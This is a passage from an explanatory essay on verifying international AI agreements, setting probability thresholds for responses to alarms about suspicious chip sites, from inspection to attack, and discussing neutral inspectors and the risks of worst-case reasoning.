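| Response | How many times worse it is to miss a violation than to act wrongly | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the site | 20 | 5% |
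| Pause its chips | 4 | 20% |
| Impose sanctions | 0.5 | 67% |
| Attack the site | 0.11 | 90% |

One alarm, at 14%, would then justify only an inspection. Two independent alarms, at 72%, would justify sanctions, but two that are often wrong together, at 21%, would barely justify a pause. Baker and colleagues recommend similarly escalating responses to ambiguous findings. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then look harder at the suspicious site, then use more intrusive methods, and in an emergency demand that the chips be switched off. They might also impose partial penalties, so that a government cannot build up a large violation from many small, doubtful ones.

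Someone still has to put values on F and M, and rivals will not agree on them. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that countries without leading AI companies should take a large part in verification. A country with such companies might be lenient with its own, or use an inspection to steal a rival's methods. The article proposes Australia, which already hosts 21 test-ban monitoring facilities, but concedes that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral. Neutral inspectors also lack a great power's intelligence services, so they would depend on tips from the countries they are supposed to be independent of.

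In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear specialists Panda and McKeon (2026) warn AI researchers against designing verification around the worst case. They say that politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has. The more dangerous a technology is, the harder governments find it to ignore the worst possibilities. Opponents of a full nuclear test ban exploited this by assuming that a country hiding a test would have ideal rock, a perfect cavity and no leaks.

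Under the formula, if a missed violation counts as infinitely bad, the probability needed to justify any response falls to zero. In the example of 10,000 sites, a government that reasoned this way would act on all 575 alarms, 495 of them false. American officials came close to reasoning this way about Iraq. But if AI could give one country a decisive lead, the harm from a missed violation, M, really is very large, and a government that responded only to near-certain violations would often respond too late. A cheap inspection that starts within days would reduce that risk more than lowering the standard of proof for sanctions or war.
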